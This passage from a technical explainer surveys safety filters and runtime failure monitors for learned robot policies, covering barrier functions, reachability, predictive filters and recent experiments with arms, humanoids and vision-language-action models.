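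A small α makes the filter intervene early and gently, which keeps braking force in reserve but requires more space and time. Close to the wall, the permitted speed is roughly α times the distance, so with α = 1 the robot needs about 2.3 seconds to get from 10 centimetres to 1, a noticeable delay for an arm that puts cups on a shelf. With a large α, the filter intervenes later and then brakes with almost full force.

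Hobbs and colleagues simulated a similar approach to a wall with Simplex and barrier filter designs. The Simplex versions accelerated fully and then switched to full braking, while the barrier filters eased off gradually and were slightly more conservative.

### Computing the largest safe set

In the wall example, h comes from a one-line physics formula. For a drone in gusty wind, there is usually no such formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes the safe set by treating safety as a game between the controller, which acts to keep the robot away from failure, and a disturbance, such as wind or a worn motor, which is always assumed to have the worst possible effect.

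Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for a collision. The computation starts at a final time, where V equals g, and works backwards:

$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_u \min_w V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \Big\}$$

Here u is the command, w the disturbance and f the model that gives the next state. The value of a state is the smaller of its margin now and the best margin the controller can secure from the next step onwards. After enough steps, V normally stops changing. The states with V ≥ 0 then form the largest safe set, and from any state outside it the disturbance can force a failure.

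For the robot and the wall, with no disturbance, V equals d − v²/(2b), so the barrier function above already describes the largest set. A filter based on V can accept every command that keeps V at zero or above and otherwise substitute the safest command, and no safe filter can interfere less. However, if the policy keeps pushing towards the edge of the set, the robot may jerk as control switches back and forth between the policy and the safest command. Where V is smooth, engineers can avoid this by using V as a barrier function.

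The obstacle is the size of the computation, which usually runs on a grid of states. With 50 grid points per variable, two variables need 2,500 points and six need about 16 billion. A six-joint arm has twelve variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and would need more than 10²⁰ points. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) puts the practical limit at six continuous variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) surveys ways to reduce the computation but describes direct application as intractable in most cases.

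### Checking for a plan after each command

Like Black-Box Simplex, a predictive safety filter searches for a safe plan that begins with the policy's command, rather than computing the whole safe set in advance. If the search fails, it keeps to the previous plan. Black-Box Simplex can only accept or reject the command, but a predictive filter can also search for the closest command from which a safe plan exists.

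Suppose the robot is 0.75 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 1.5 metres per second, and the policy commands full acceleration. Accelerating for one period and then braking would take 0.795 metres, so a Simplex module would reject the command and brake. A predictive filter would instead command an acceleration of 0.46 m/s², which leaves just enough room to stop.

Real robots do not follow their plans exactly. Some filters therefore surround the plan with a "tube" wide enough for the largest expected deviation and keep the whole tube clear of obstacles. This makes the optimisation problem in every control period much larger. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) uses racing as its benchmark because many earlier demonstrations had used small or nearly linear systems that stayed well within their limits.

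### One theorem behind the three methods

Hsu and colleagues show that all three methods are cases of one theorem. Every filter has a fallback controller, a monitor that judges commands and an intervention rule that changes them. The theorem sets two conditions:

- The monitor passes a command only if the fallback could keep the robot safe afterwards.
- Whenever the fallback's own command would pass, the intervention rule outputs a command that passes.

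If the robot starts in a state where the fallback's command passes the filter's check, it stays safe under any policy. As in the Simplex proof, each command the filter permits leaves the robot with a safe command for the next step. The filter only has to keep the fallback available, so the robot might never use it.

| Method | What the monitor checks | Fallback | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
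| Control barrier function | h does not fall too fast | The command that raises h fastest | Finding h |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | V stays at zero or above | The command that maximises V | More than about six state variables |
| Predictive filter | A safe plan still exists | The rest of the last safe plan | Finding a plan in time |

Since all of these filters are safe when their assumptions hold, designers can compare them by how much they interfere with the policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three related designs by the set of states in which each leaves the policy's commands unchanged.

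### Commands held between updates

The barrier theorem assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but a real computer updates the command at intervals and holds it in between. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) explains that the robot then acts on a command calculated for a state it has already left, which can break the guarantee. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) point out in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that meeting the barrier condition only at the update times is not enough.

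The robot near the wall provides a counterexample. Let α be 10 and suppose the robot is 0.7875 m from the wall, moving towards it at 1.5 m/s. Then h is 0.225, and the formula permits an acceleration of up to 1 m/s². After 0.1 seconds at that acceleration, the robot is 0.6325 m from the wall, moving at 1.6 m/s, and needs 0.64 m to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the wall at about 0.17 m/s.

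Hsu and colleagues require α to be less than one divided by the control period, a limit of 10 here, but their proof does not include the error that builds up between updates. A lower α would not remove the problem entirely. If the robot is stationary against the wall, dh/dt is zero whatever the command, so the filter lets it accelerate into the wall for one period.

Breeden and colleagues restore the guarantee by tightening the condition enough to cover the largest possible change in dh/dt before the next update. For the robot in the example, with α = 10, their least cautious method leaves a margin of 7.5 millimetres in front of the wall. They prove that this method tightens the condition at most half as much as the simplest alternative does. In simulations of a spacecraft turning and a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle, the new methods completed tasks that an older one could not.

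The basic theorem does not account for discrete time, but this flaw can be managed by giving up only a few millimetres. Predictive filters include the holding period in their plans, but they still have to check for collisions between the planned time steps.

### Limits on the motors and brakes

Actuator limits threaten the requirement that some available command always meets the condition. Suppose an engineer chooses the plain distance d as the barrier function. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the command at all, so the filter has nothing to adjust. Ames and colleagues describe exponential barrier functions, which solve this by constraining the second derivative as well. For the robot near the wall, one version gives

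$$u \le 4d - 4v$$

with d in metres and v in metres per second. At 0.75 metres and 1.5 metres per second, this demands braking at 3 m/s², but the robot can manage only 2. The optimisation problem then has no solution, although the robot could still stop with 19 centimetres to spare. The theorem no longer applies because the engineer chose a function that ignores the brakes.

Ames and colleagues also describe a remedy. The engineer picks an evasive manoeuvre the robot can perform, such as braking or swerving, and defines h as the smallest clearance the robot would have if it started that manoeuvre now. Under mild conditions, the manoeuvre always satisfies the filter. For full braking, this method gives d − v²/(2b) again. For more complicated robots, the filter has to simulate the manoeuvre and work out how the result changes with each state variable, which takes much more computation as the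 number of variables grows.

Barrier functions are also said to bring a robot back if noise pushes it slightly outside the safe set, but this depends on actuator limits. Outside the set, h is negative, and the condition forces it to rise until the robot is back inside. The robot near the wall can't recover this way, because raising h while moving towards the wall would require braking harder than b. *Physical AI* (2026) accordingly lists a fallback for failed optimisation among a filter's requirements, along with feasible corrections and fresh state estimates. For a robot near people, that fallback could be an ordinary protective stop.

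### Errors in the model

Like the Simplex proof, the barrier theorem holds only if the model is accurate. On the slippery floor from the Simplex example, where braking falls from 2 to 1.5 m/s², a filter with α = 10 starts to slow the robot 0.71 metres from the wall, but the robot needs 0.75 metres to stop, so it hits the wall. With α = 1 or 2, the filter never requires braking above 1.3 m/s², so the robot stops in time.

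The gentler settings help here but do not restore the guarantee. If a box falls into the robot's path 0.7 metres ahead, the robot hits it whatever the value of α. To restore the guarantee, the engineer has to use the worst expected braking in the formula, which gives h = d − v²/3. At 1.5 metres and 1.5 metres per second, a filter with α = 2 then permits no acceleration, instead of the 0.5 m/s² it permitted before. The guarantee now holds only if the robot can brake at 1.5 m/s² or better on the floor. Sensing errors need a similar bound, as they do for Simplex.

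People are the hardest disturbance to bound. A filter designed for the worst possible human movement at every moment may leave the robot unable to move at all, which Hsu and colleagues call the "freezing robot" problem. Some filters use a person's observed behavior to narrow the range of movements they guard against. These filters interfere less, but they usually can't guarantee safety for all time, because the guarantee depends on the person continuing to behave as predicted.

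### When the safe set is itself learned

For a six-joint arm among obstacles, nobody can write down a good h or compute V on a grid, so researchers train neural networks to approximate them. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) reviews several training methods, including learning from expert demonstrations and penalising a network wherever it violates the barrier condition at sampled states. But the theorem applies only if the condition holds at every safe state, and training tests only a finite number of them. Between the samples, the network may label an unsafe state as safe, or define a safe set that the robot cannot stay in.

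The same review mentions two kinds of checks. Exact verification proves the condition for all states and is available for networks built from ReLU units, which are simple piecewise linear functions. If it succeeds, the theorem applies again, at least for the model. Conformal prediction uses test samples to bound the probability of an error. That bound is weaker because it assumes the robot will meet states similar to those in the test.

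*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) shows where the proof for model predictive control fails when the safe set is learned. In this method, the robot plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Each plan must end in a safe set that is control invariant, meaning that from every state in it some command keeps the robot inside. This ensures that a robot with a plan now will also have one at the next step. The proof constructs the next plan by dropping the first command of the old one and adding a final command that keeps the robot in the set.

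With a learned set, that final command may not exist. The rest of the current plan is still safe if the model is right, but the robot is no longer guaranteed to find another plan before this one runs out. Control engineers call that guarantee recursive feasibility.

Making the learned set smaller does not necessarily help. Suppose a network correctly accepts the state where the robot is 0.6 metres from the wall and moving at 1.5 metres per second, but wrongly rejects the slower, closer states the robot must pass through to stop. Every state in the learned set is then safe, but the robot cannot stay in the set.

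Lunardi and colleagues tested learned sets for a simulated arm on 100,000 states near the edge. The solver found no way to satisfy the standard condition in 0.91% of the states with four moving joints and 0.72% with five. The researchers also define weaker conditions, which let the robot leave the set if it can return within a limited number of steps, and prove that three existing planning methods need only these. The weakest condition failed in 0.02% of the states with four joints and 0.07% with five. However, the theorem still requires zero failures, and establishing the weaker conditions exactly is as hard as establishing the original one.

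As a further protection, the controller can abort the task if it finds no new plan. The robot then follows the old plan while the computer works out how to stop from that plan's last state. This requires only that the robot can stop from every state in the learned set and that the calculation finishes in time, even if the robot cannot stay in the set. To make it more likely that the robot can stop, Lunardi and colleagues take a fixed percentage off the speeds that the network classes as safe.

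With a reduction of more than 30%, their best method hit an obstacle or a joint limit in less than 2% of 400 simulated four-second tasks. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with targets close to obstacles, but this failure rate is still far above the one dangerous failure per million hours allowed at the least strict end of PL d. Failures became more common when the simulated arm's masses and inertias differed from those in the model.

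A much simpler controller required every plan to end at a standstill, so it needed no learned set, and it never failed in the 400 tasks. Its score on a measure of tracking error and effort was always more than 30% above the optimum, compared with about 15% to 18% for the methods with learned sets. Learning the safe set therefore improved performance but reduced safety in this experiment.

Hsu and colleagues describe a safer way to use learning, with the same division of work as Black-Box Simplex. A network proposes the fallback manoeuvre, and the filter simulates that manoeuvre under the worst assumed disturbances before it accepts the policy's command. If the model and the assumed disturbances are right, the network's mistakes make the filter more restrictive but not unsafe.

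## Experiments with safety layers around learned policies

The proofs apply to mathematical models of robots, so researchers also test safety layers around real policies. They usually report how often the robot breaks a safety constraint with and without the layer, and how many tasks it still completes. In recent experiments, the layers prevented many violations and sometimes all of them. The loss of completed tasks ranged from almost none to nearly all, depending largely on how well the policy coped when the layer changed its commands.

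### Intervening only where verification fails

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits a policy into two networks. The large one processes camera images and the instruction, and sends a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 to the small one. The small network also receives simple sensor readings, such as 11 laser distances, and chooses the action. Existing verification programs can analyse the small network because it has only two layers of 32 units, but they cannot analyse the large one.

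Before the robot runs, the program divides the small network's possible inputs into regions. It certifies a region if the small network chooses no forbidden action there, such as driving forward when the lasers measure an obstacle just ahead. The certificate must hold for every list of numbers the large network could send, so the large network's hallucinations about the scene cannot invalidate it. During operation, actions in certified regions go straight to the motors. In other regions, a shield checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

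Corsi and colleagues tested each simulated policy in 100 episodes and averaged the results over three random seeds. Each arrow in the table points from the result without the shield to the result with it.

| Simulated robot | Inputs certified | Violations | Success | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc in a flat arena | 99.4% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 0.09% |
| Wheeled Stretch 2 indoors, custom large network | 78.9% | 1.3% → 0% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 0.12% |
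| The same robot with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Four-legged Unitree GO2 outdoors | 82.7% | 1.6% → 0% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 0.74% |

With SmolVLA, the shield replaced about one action in 90, yet success fell by 12 percentage points. The certified share was higher than for the custom network, so it does not reliably predict how much shielding reduces success. The reduction also depends on how often the robot enters uncertified regions and on whether the replacement action helps with the task, which the shield does not guarantee.

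The certificate is statistical. At most a share ρ of the certified region may be wrong, here 0.5% with 99.99% confidence. If V is the certified share of all inputs, the theorem gives

$$\text{violation rate} \le \rho \, V \, k$$

where k measures how strongly the robot's visits concentrate on its most common inputs. If the indoor robot with the custom network visited all inputs equally often, k would be 1 and the bound 0.4%. If it visited some inputs 100 times more densely than that, the bound would be 39%, which is useless. The zeros in the table are therefore mainly an experimental result, not a consequence of the theorem.

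A physical Stretch 2 robot collided in 5 of 18 test episodes without the shield and in none with it. It reached its goal in 61% of episodes either way, so the shield seems to have turned collisions into harmless failures rather than successes.

### Braking on the path or steering off it

Robot arms near people are a harder test because the hazard moves. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested a Franka FR3 arm on three tasks: sorting blocks while a person takes some of them, taking a block from a person's hand, and putting a forkful of food into a mouth. They used SmolVLA for one set of handovers and diffusion policies for everything else. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of movements.

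Their layer turns this sequence into a trajectory and calculates everywhere the robot and the person could be in the next moments. If they could collide with too much energy, it slows or stops the arm without leaving the planned path. As in Black-Box Simplex, it always keeps a verified stopping manoeuvre in reserve. The layer allows no contact with a moving arm during sorting, but in the other tasks it allows contact up to 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 for a clamped hand and 0.001 near the eye. For an arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms, those limits would correspond to about 33, 7 and 2 centimetres per second.

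Römer and colleagues ran each combination of task and policy 30 times. Without the layer, the policies completed 79% of runs on average, but every run broke the safety constraint and the arm spent 56% of the time in an unsafe state. With the layer, they completed 80% of runs, and no run broke the constraint. An unsafe state means that a harmful collision was possible given how fast the person could move, not that the arm hit anyone. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a cut-out mouth.

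On the sorting task, they also tried a filter based on a control barrier function, which succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 80% for braking. The barrier filter pushed the arm sideways into positions that did not occur in the demonstrations, and the policy often failed to recover. Braking avoids this problem because the arm stays on its path. The policy's inputs include images and joint angles but no speeds, so they do not show whether the arm has slowed down.

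In simulation, the robot completed 4% of runs across three tasks with the barrier filter, compared with 69% with braking under the no-contact rule. The original controller completed 91%, but converting its commands into joint trajectories that the braking layer could check reduced this to 70%, even with braking switched off. The policies tested on physical hardware already produced joint commands, and in a test without a person, the conversion did not lower their success rate.

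If an arm only brakes for obstacles, a box left in its path will make it wait forever. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this case by placing an obstacle on the direct path in every run. One of two vision-language-action models, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence or GR00T N1.5 from NVIDIA, controlled a Franka Panda arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. A barrier filter kept an ellipsoid around the gripper from touching one around the obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 runs completed, first for the sponge task and then for the drawer task.

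| Demonstrations used for training | Filter | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | No | 30%, 45% | 35%, 70% | All |
| Direct paths | Yes | 5%, 5% | 40%, 40% | None |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | Yes | 65%, 75% | 75%, 70% | None |
| Several ways around an obstacle | Yes | 75%, 90% | 75%, 90% | None |

With ordinary training, the filter made π0.5 perfectly safe, but the policy finished only one run in 20. Training on more varied movements restored most of the lost ability without increasing the number of demonstrations, which stayed at 200 per policy. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues combined 100 obstacle-avoiding sponge demonstrations with 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs instead of 5%.

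These results qualify one of the main attractions of an outer layer, which is that developers can change the policy without revising the safety argument. The argument may still hold after such a change, but a new policy that was never trained to recover from the layer's corrections may no longer perform the task.

### Filters that locate hazards by camera

Römer and colleagues gave their safety layer measured positions with known error limits. Homes and most workshops have no such measurements, so a safety layer there may have to identify hazards from images.

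*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter for an unmodified π0.5 policy. At the start of a task, a vision-language model identifies the object to protect, a detector finds it in the image, and a depth camera provides its shape. The filter then tracks the object as it moves and keeps five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm away from it.

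On a physical SO-101 arm, the filter reduced contact with the hazard from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16, while completed placements fell from 13 to 11. In simulation, with 624 runs for each of six kinds of hazard motion, the share of runs in which the protected object moved more than a millimetre fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. Task success hardly changed, going from 62.9% to 61.4%. Counting only runs in which the robot touched the object, the share disturbed fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

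Camera errors explain only some of the remaining failures. When the hazard moved 300 millimetres away, the filter failed to protect it in 22.4% of runs. Giving the filter the object's exact shape and motion reduced this only to 18.4%. The filter also approximates how the forearm moves, leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded, and ignores the hazard's speed between updates. When its optimisation problem has no solution, it sends the policy's original command to the motors, although the proofs for safety filters require a safe fallback.

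Steering filters do not always reduce success. *VLPSA* (2026) proposes a filter that covers the whole arm, and reports higher overall raw success in simulation with the filter than without it. In one group of tasks, raw success fell, but the share of tasks completed without a collision nearly doubled. Some failures occurred when the policy tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

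### Humanoids and their balance

On a humanoid, a correction to one hand affects the whole body. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. A learned policy made the robot follow a prescribed reaching motion that passed through a basketball, and the filter was meant to keep the robot outside a virtual sphere around the ball.

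Operators pressed the emergency stop in 5 of 10 trials with TWIST2, a tracker trained without the filter, because the robot thrashed. The robot also violated the virtual boundary 47% of the time. After further training with the filter on, none of 10 trials needed an emergency stop, and violations fell to 8% of the time. A second tracker, SONIC, needed no emergency stops before or after further training. Its violations fell from 7.6% to 5.2% of the time with further training, but its average position error rose from 5.5 to 12.2 centimetres.

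Mohnot and colleagues trace the thrashing to three mismatches. The filter changes how the robot responds to commands, so the tracker's learned balancing movements no longer work as they did in training. The tracker keeps driving toward the blocked position while the filter pushes back, which can make the arm oscillate. The tracker also has no information about the obstacle, so it cannot steer around it.

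In simulation, giving TWIST2 information about the nearest constraint worked better than penalising it for corrections. Training with the filter alone left violations in 19.3% of time steps. Adding penalties reduced this to 15.5%, adding the information to 5.0%, and adding both to 1.7%. The physical experiment had no condition without a filter, so it does not establish whether the first robot would have been safer without one. But it shows that a safety layer can create a new hazard, because a thrashing humanoid endangers people who are not near the ball.

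One way to reduce this risk is to correct only the walking direction and speed and leave the joints to the gait controller. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) tested this on a simulated G1 walking among up to two bins at no more than 0.5 metres per second in each direction. A simple controller steered towards the goal without avoiding obstacles, and a learned gait carried out its commands. Collisions fell from 49% of runs to 18% when the filter used a laser scanner and a camera, and to 30% with a camera alone. Collision-free success rose from 55% to 79% with both sensors. The filter approximates Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a neural network, so it does not guarantee safety.

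### Training the policy to be safe instead

A policy that never made dangerous movements would need no filter, which would avoid the problems with unfamiliar corrections. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how safe a policy can become through safe examples alone. They generated 19,664 collision-free demonstrations in simulation, trained eight vision-language-action models on them, and counted any task with a safety violation as failed.

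The best model overall, π0.5, succeeded in 35% to 89% of runs, depending on the type and difficulty of the task. When it had to move around human hands holding unfamiliar objects, it succeeded in 51% and collided in 10%. A conventional motion planner with full knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87% and never collided.

Collisions fell slowly with more data. With 50 demonstrations per task instead of 500, the collision rate in that test was 12.7%. If each further tenfold increase in data also cut collisions by about a fifth, it would take about ten of them to reach 1%. Two data points cannot establish a trend, but they give little reason to expect that more demonstrations of the same kind will be enough. In one tabletop test, moving the objects to new places raised collisions from 2.7% to 6.3%.

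Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing the π0.5 policies they had trained on more varied movements with and without the filter. Without the filter, the policy trained on varied paths for the sponge task avoided collisions in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. The policy trained to go around obstacles did so in 65% and 35%. With the filter on, both policies avoided collisions in every run.

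Hazards that designers know about before training can also persist. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that rewards often already penalise a humanoid for hitting itself. But in simulation, the TWIST2 tracker made the robot's arms collide as soon as it received a reference motion with crossed arms. Correcting the reference beforehand did not reliably prevent violations, because the tracker did not follow the corrected motion exactly.

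*CBF-RL* (2025) argues for removing the safety layer after training, because a policy that always has a filter may never learn the constraint itself. The failed pendulum policies from the Neural Simplex experiments support that concern. *CBF-RL* trains a humanoid to climb stairs with a barrier filter and safety rewards, then runs the finished policy without the filter. A successful climb without the filter shows that the policy can stay safe, but it doesn't show how often the policy fails.

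On this evidence, training is a good way to make a safety filter's interventions rarer and easier to recover from, but a poor substitute for the filter. Running without a filter makes most sense where no reliable one exists, or where its corrections would make the robot fall.

### Hazards outside speed, force and position

Even a perfect collision filter would let a robot put a hot pan on a plastic chopping board, as long as the arm moved slowly and gently and stayed inside its permitted workspace. A barrier function that depends only on position and speed has the same value for a hot pan as for a cold one, so no choice of settings can make the filter distinguish them. Similarly, a speed limit does not stop a robot from handing someone a knife blade-first, because the limit does not depend on which end points at the person.

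Semantic safety is a robot's ability to avoid harm that depends on what objects are and how people use them. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their verified layer does not cover it. They give the example of a glass cup placed near the edge of a table, a hazard that a robot can recognise only from rich sensor data such as images.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tests whether general-purpose AI models recognise undesirable situations for robots. The paper also proposes robot constitutions, which are lists of plain-language rules that a model uses to judge what to do. Generative models write the rules by summarising how to prevent particular bad situations. An automatic process then amends the rules, and some of the amendments bring the judgements of a model using the constitution closer to the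 benchmark's answers.

Cui and colleagues tested two models designed for robots. Each model received a picture of a scene and an instruction, and had to decide whether the instructed action was safe. The table shows how often each model refused a dangerous instruction.

| Type of instruction | RoboBrain2.0-7B | RynnBrain-CoP |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious | 80% | 56% |
| Dangerous because of its physical consequences | 40% | 72% |
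| Subtle trap | 20% | 36% |

Each figure covers five tasks with ten attempts each. Even the better model accepted almost two thirds of the subtle traps. The refusal rate also leaves out mistaken refusals, so a model that rejected every instruction would score 100%. The models only judged still pictures, so the test does not measure whether a robot would carry out a safe instruction safely.

### Turning images and language into limits

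A filter can cover some semantic hazards if another system translates them into geometric constraints. A vision-language model might identify a pan as hot and a board as plastic, and a barrier function could then keep the two at least ten centimetres apart. The barrier enforces this distance reliably only if the model has labelled both objects correctly.

Agarwal found this weakness in the part of the system that names the hazard. In 6 of 624 simulated runs (about 1%), the model chose a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected the wrong object. These runs were too few to change the overall collision rate, but the error was the same every time. A robot that repeated such a task once an hour with a 1% error rate would protect the wrong object about once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the highest rate PL d allows.

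*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters that receive the constraint as an instruction, using 50 scenes per task. Filters with access to the simulator's true state protected the robot more reliably and completed more tasks. Filters working from images and language still reduced collisions, but collision rates remained high on the grasping and wiping tasks.

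A filter must also let the robot touch the object it is supposed to pick up. At every step, *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the policy's attention, the internal weights that indicate which parts of an image influence its output, to identify the likely target and remove it from the list of obstacles. This solves the problem in *VLPSA*, where the filter blocked the object the policy was trying to grasp, but it makes the filter depend on the policy. If the policy's attention settles on a wine glass instead of the cup, the filter may stop protecting the glass just as the arm reaches for it.

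These experiments suggest that hard limits alone are not enough to make a general-purpose robot safe, though defenders of layered design can still argue that the limits are necessary. Feng and colleagues point out that checking the meaning of an instruction is also not enough, because approving it does not guarantee that the resulting movement will stay within the robot's physical limits. They recommend checking both the instruction and the movement, with hardware safeguards beneath these checks.

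How much a low speed limit helps depends on the hazard. If the semantic check misses a knife, the limit still gives the person time to pull away and reduces the energy of any contact. It doesn't protect the plastic board, which a hot pan will melt however slowly it arrives. A temperature sensor in the gripper would help more there, because it would turn part of the semantic problem into a measurement that a simple controller can check. Designers can also ban whole classes of objects, but a kitchen robot that may not hold knives or hot pans is much less useful.

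Designers can also let the semantic model add restrictions but never remove them, so that the ordinary limits still apply if it overlooks a hazard. Exempting the target object breaks this rule, so designers would need to justify the exemption separately, for example by allowing contact only at low force.

### Small trials and simulated contact

The best physical results are runs of zeros, but the runs are short. As with the test hours needed for an AI safety function, a perfect record only limits how high the failure rate could be. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure per trial is

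$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The value of p is 15% for the 18 shielded episodes with the Stretch robot, 14% for 20 runs in one of Huang and colleagues' settings, and about 10% for 30 runs in one of Römer and colleagues' settings. The SO-101 arm had 3 contacts in 16 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 46%.

The gap is larger when measured in hours. Römer and colleagues' successful sorting runs lasted about 33 seconds each, so 30 of them total about 16 minutes. With no violations in that time, the data rule out only rates above about 11 per hour, which is roughly ten million times the rate allowed at the weak end of PL d. The comparison is rough because a Performance Level concerns hardware failures, but no laboratory trial of this size can show that these layers meet such a low rate. That evidence has to come from the proofs, and the trials mainly test whether the proofs'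 assumptions are realistic.

The trials also don't measure how often people would get hurt in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues put an obstacle in the way every time, which is an efficient way to compare filters but doesn't show how often obstacles block a real robot. Some experiments also relied on equipment that a home would not have. Mohnot and colleagues tracked the robot and the ball with a motion-capture system, and Li's physical setup ran the filter on an external computer with a powerful graphics card.

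Simulation allows far more runs, but its physics can distort the count. *VLPSA* describes a simulator that calculates contact from simplified shapes, some of them larger than the visible objects. An arm can therefore hit something that neither the camera nor the filter detects, and the jolt can push the arm into the visible object, which overstates the danger. Simulation may also miss real dangers. Cui and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot fully reproduce real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour.

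Some physical demonstrations provide no rates. *FAITH* (2026) trains a humanoid policy through a learned filter and shows a G1 recovering its balance after a push while avoiding boxes. It reports no safety statistics for the physical robot and does not measure the effects of sensor noise or delays, as it acknowledges.

The physical studies mostly test safety layers that their own authors designed, and the teams overlap. Römer and Schoellig worked on both Franka studies, so the finding that steering filters can severely impair an unprepared policy does not yet come from two fully separate groups.

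## Experiments on detecting that a policy is failing

A collision filter can keep a robot arm away from people even while the policy repeatedly closes the gripper on empty air. Detecting that kind of failure requires a runtime monitor, which watches the policy as it works. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a monitor as a function that computes one score from the robot's observations and actions so far, with an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Manganaris and colleagues note that monitoring scales better to large policies than verification in advance, but gives weaker guarantees.

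### Signals of failure

An out-of-distribution input is one warning sign that a policy may be failing. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor for diffusion policies and similar models that checks for such inputs with two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on data from successful runs. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar images, so FIPER uses the difference to score how unfamiliar an input is.

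Unfamiliar inputs often don't make a policy fail. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) changed the lighting, camera angle, wording or layout in 1,400 simulated runs of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, and 751 runs still succeeded. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, used as a failure warning, would have raised a false alarm in all 751.

A second sign of failure is disagreement between predicted actions. Because a diffusion policy's output is partly random, a monitor can sample several action sequences for the same image and compare them. Variance is a misleading measure of their disagreement, because a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side produces two very different sequences, both good. FIPER instead measures entropy, which stays low when the samples fall into a few tight groups. It raises an alarm only if the inputs are unusual and the entropy is high. Engineers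 can also compare several separately trained models, but *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) leaves that method out of its tests, partly because of the computation it requires.

Most policies plan a sequence of movements, carry out the first few and plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) treats persistent disagreement between the overlapping parts as a sign of failure. This detects jerky, erratic motion well. To detect a policy that keeps repeating the same failed grasp, it adds a second score, which measures how far the network's internal activations are from those on the training data.

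Other monitors learn directly from activations. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on activations from successful and failed runs. Failures in different tasks produced similar activations, so the monitor also worked on tasks outside its training. It gave a random failed run a higher failure score than a random successful one 78% of the time on new simulated tasks, compared with 81% on familiar ones. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, which splits the activations into named features such as "gripper near bowl". If the feature for closing the gripper is active and "gripper near bowl" is not, the policy is probably closing the gripper too early.

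None of these signals is reliable when a policy is confidently wrong, for example when its actions are steady but don't follow the instruction. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), therefore also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. This can catch a robot that stalls or drifts smoothly off course, but usually only after the error is visible. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) is designed to detect failures earlier by predicting the consequences of an action before the robot executes it.

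### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Conformal prediction is a common way to choose the threshold. It requires only past successful runs and a tolerated false alarm rate δ:

1. Collect M successful runs and record the highest score in each.
2. Sort the M values from lowest to highest.
3. Use the value in place k as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

With 50 runs and δ = 10%, k is 46. The highest score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8%.

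The proof holds for any distribution of scores, but a tighter bound requires more runs. With ten runs, the bound can't be lower than 1/11, about 9%, and a bound of 1% requires at least 99 runs. FIPER had ten runs for each of its two physical tasks.

Scores often start low and rise during a run, so a fixed threshold may be too lenient early on. Xu and colleagues use a threshold that varies with time and has the same kind of guarantee. At each moment it equals the average score of the successful runs plus a margin, and the margins are wide enough that the required share of successful runs stays below the threshold throughout.

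This guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it perfectly while missing every failure. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and the experiments show how much depends on that:

- FIPER's thresholds had nominal false alarm rates of 1% to 10%, but the measured average was 16% even with the guaranteed type. The tests included successful runs with altered objects and layouts, which the guarantee does not cover.
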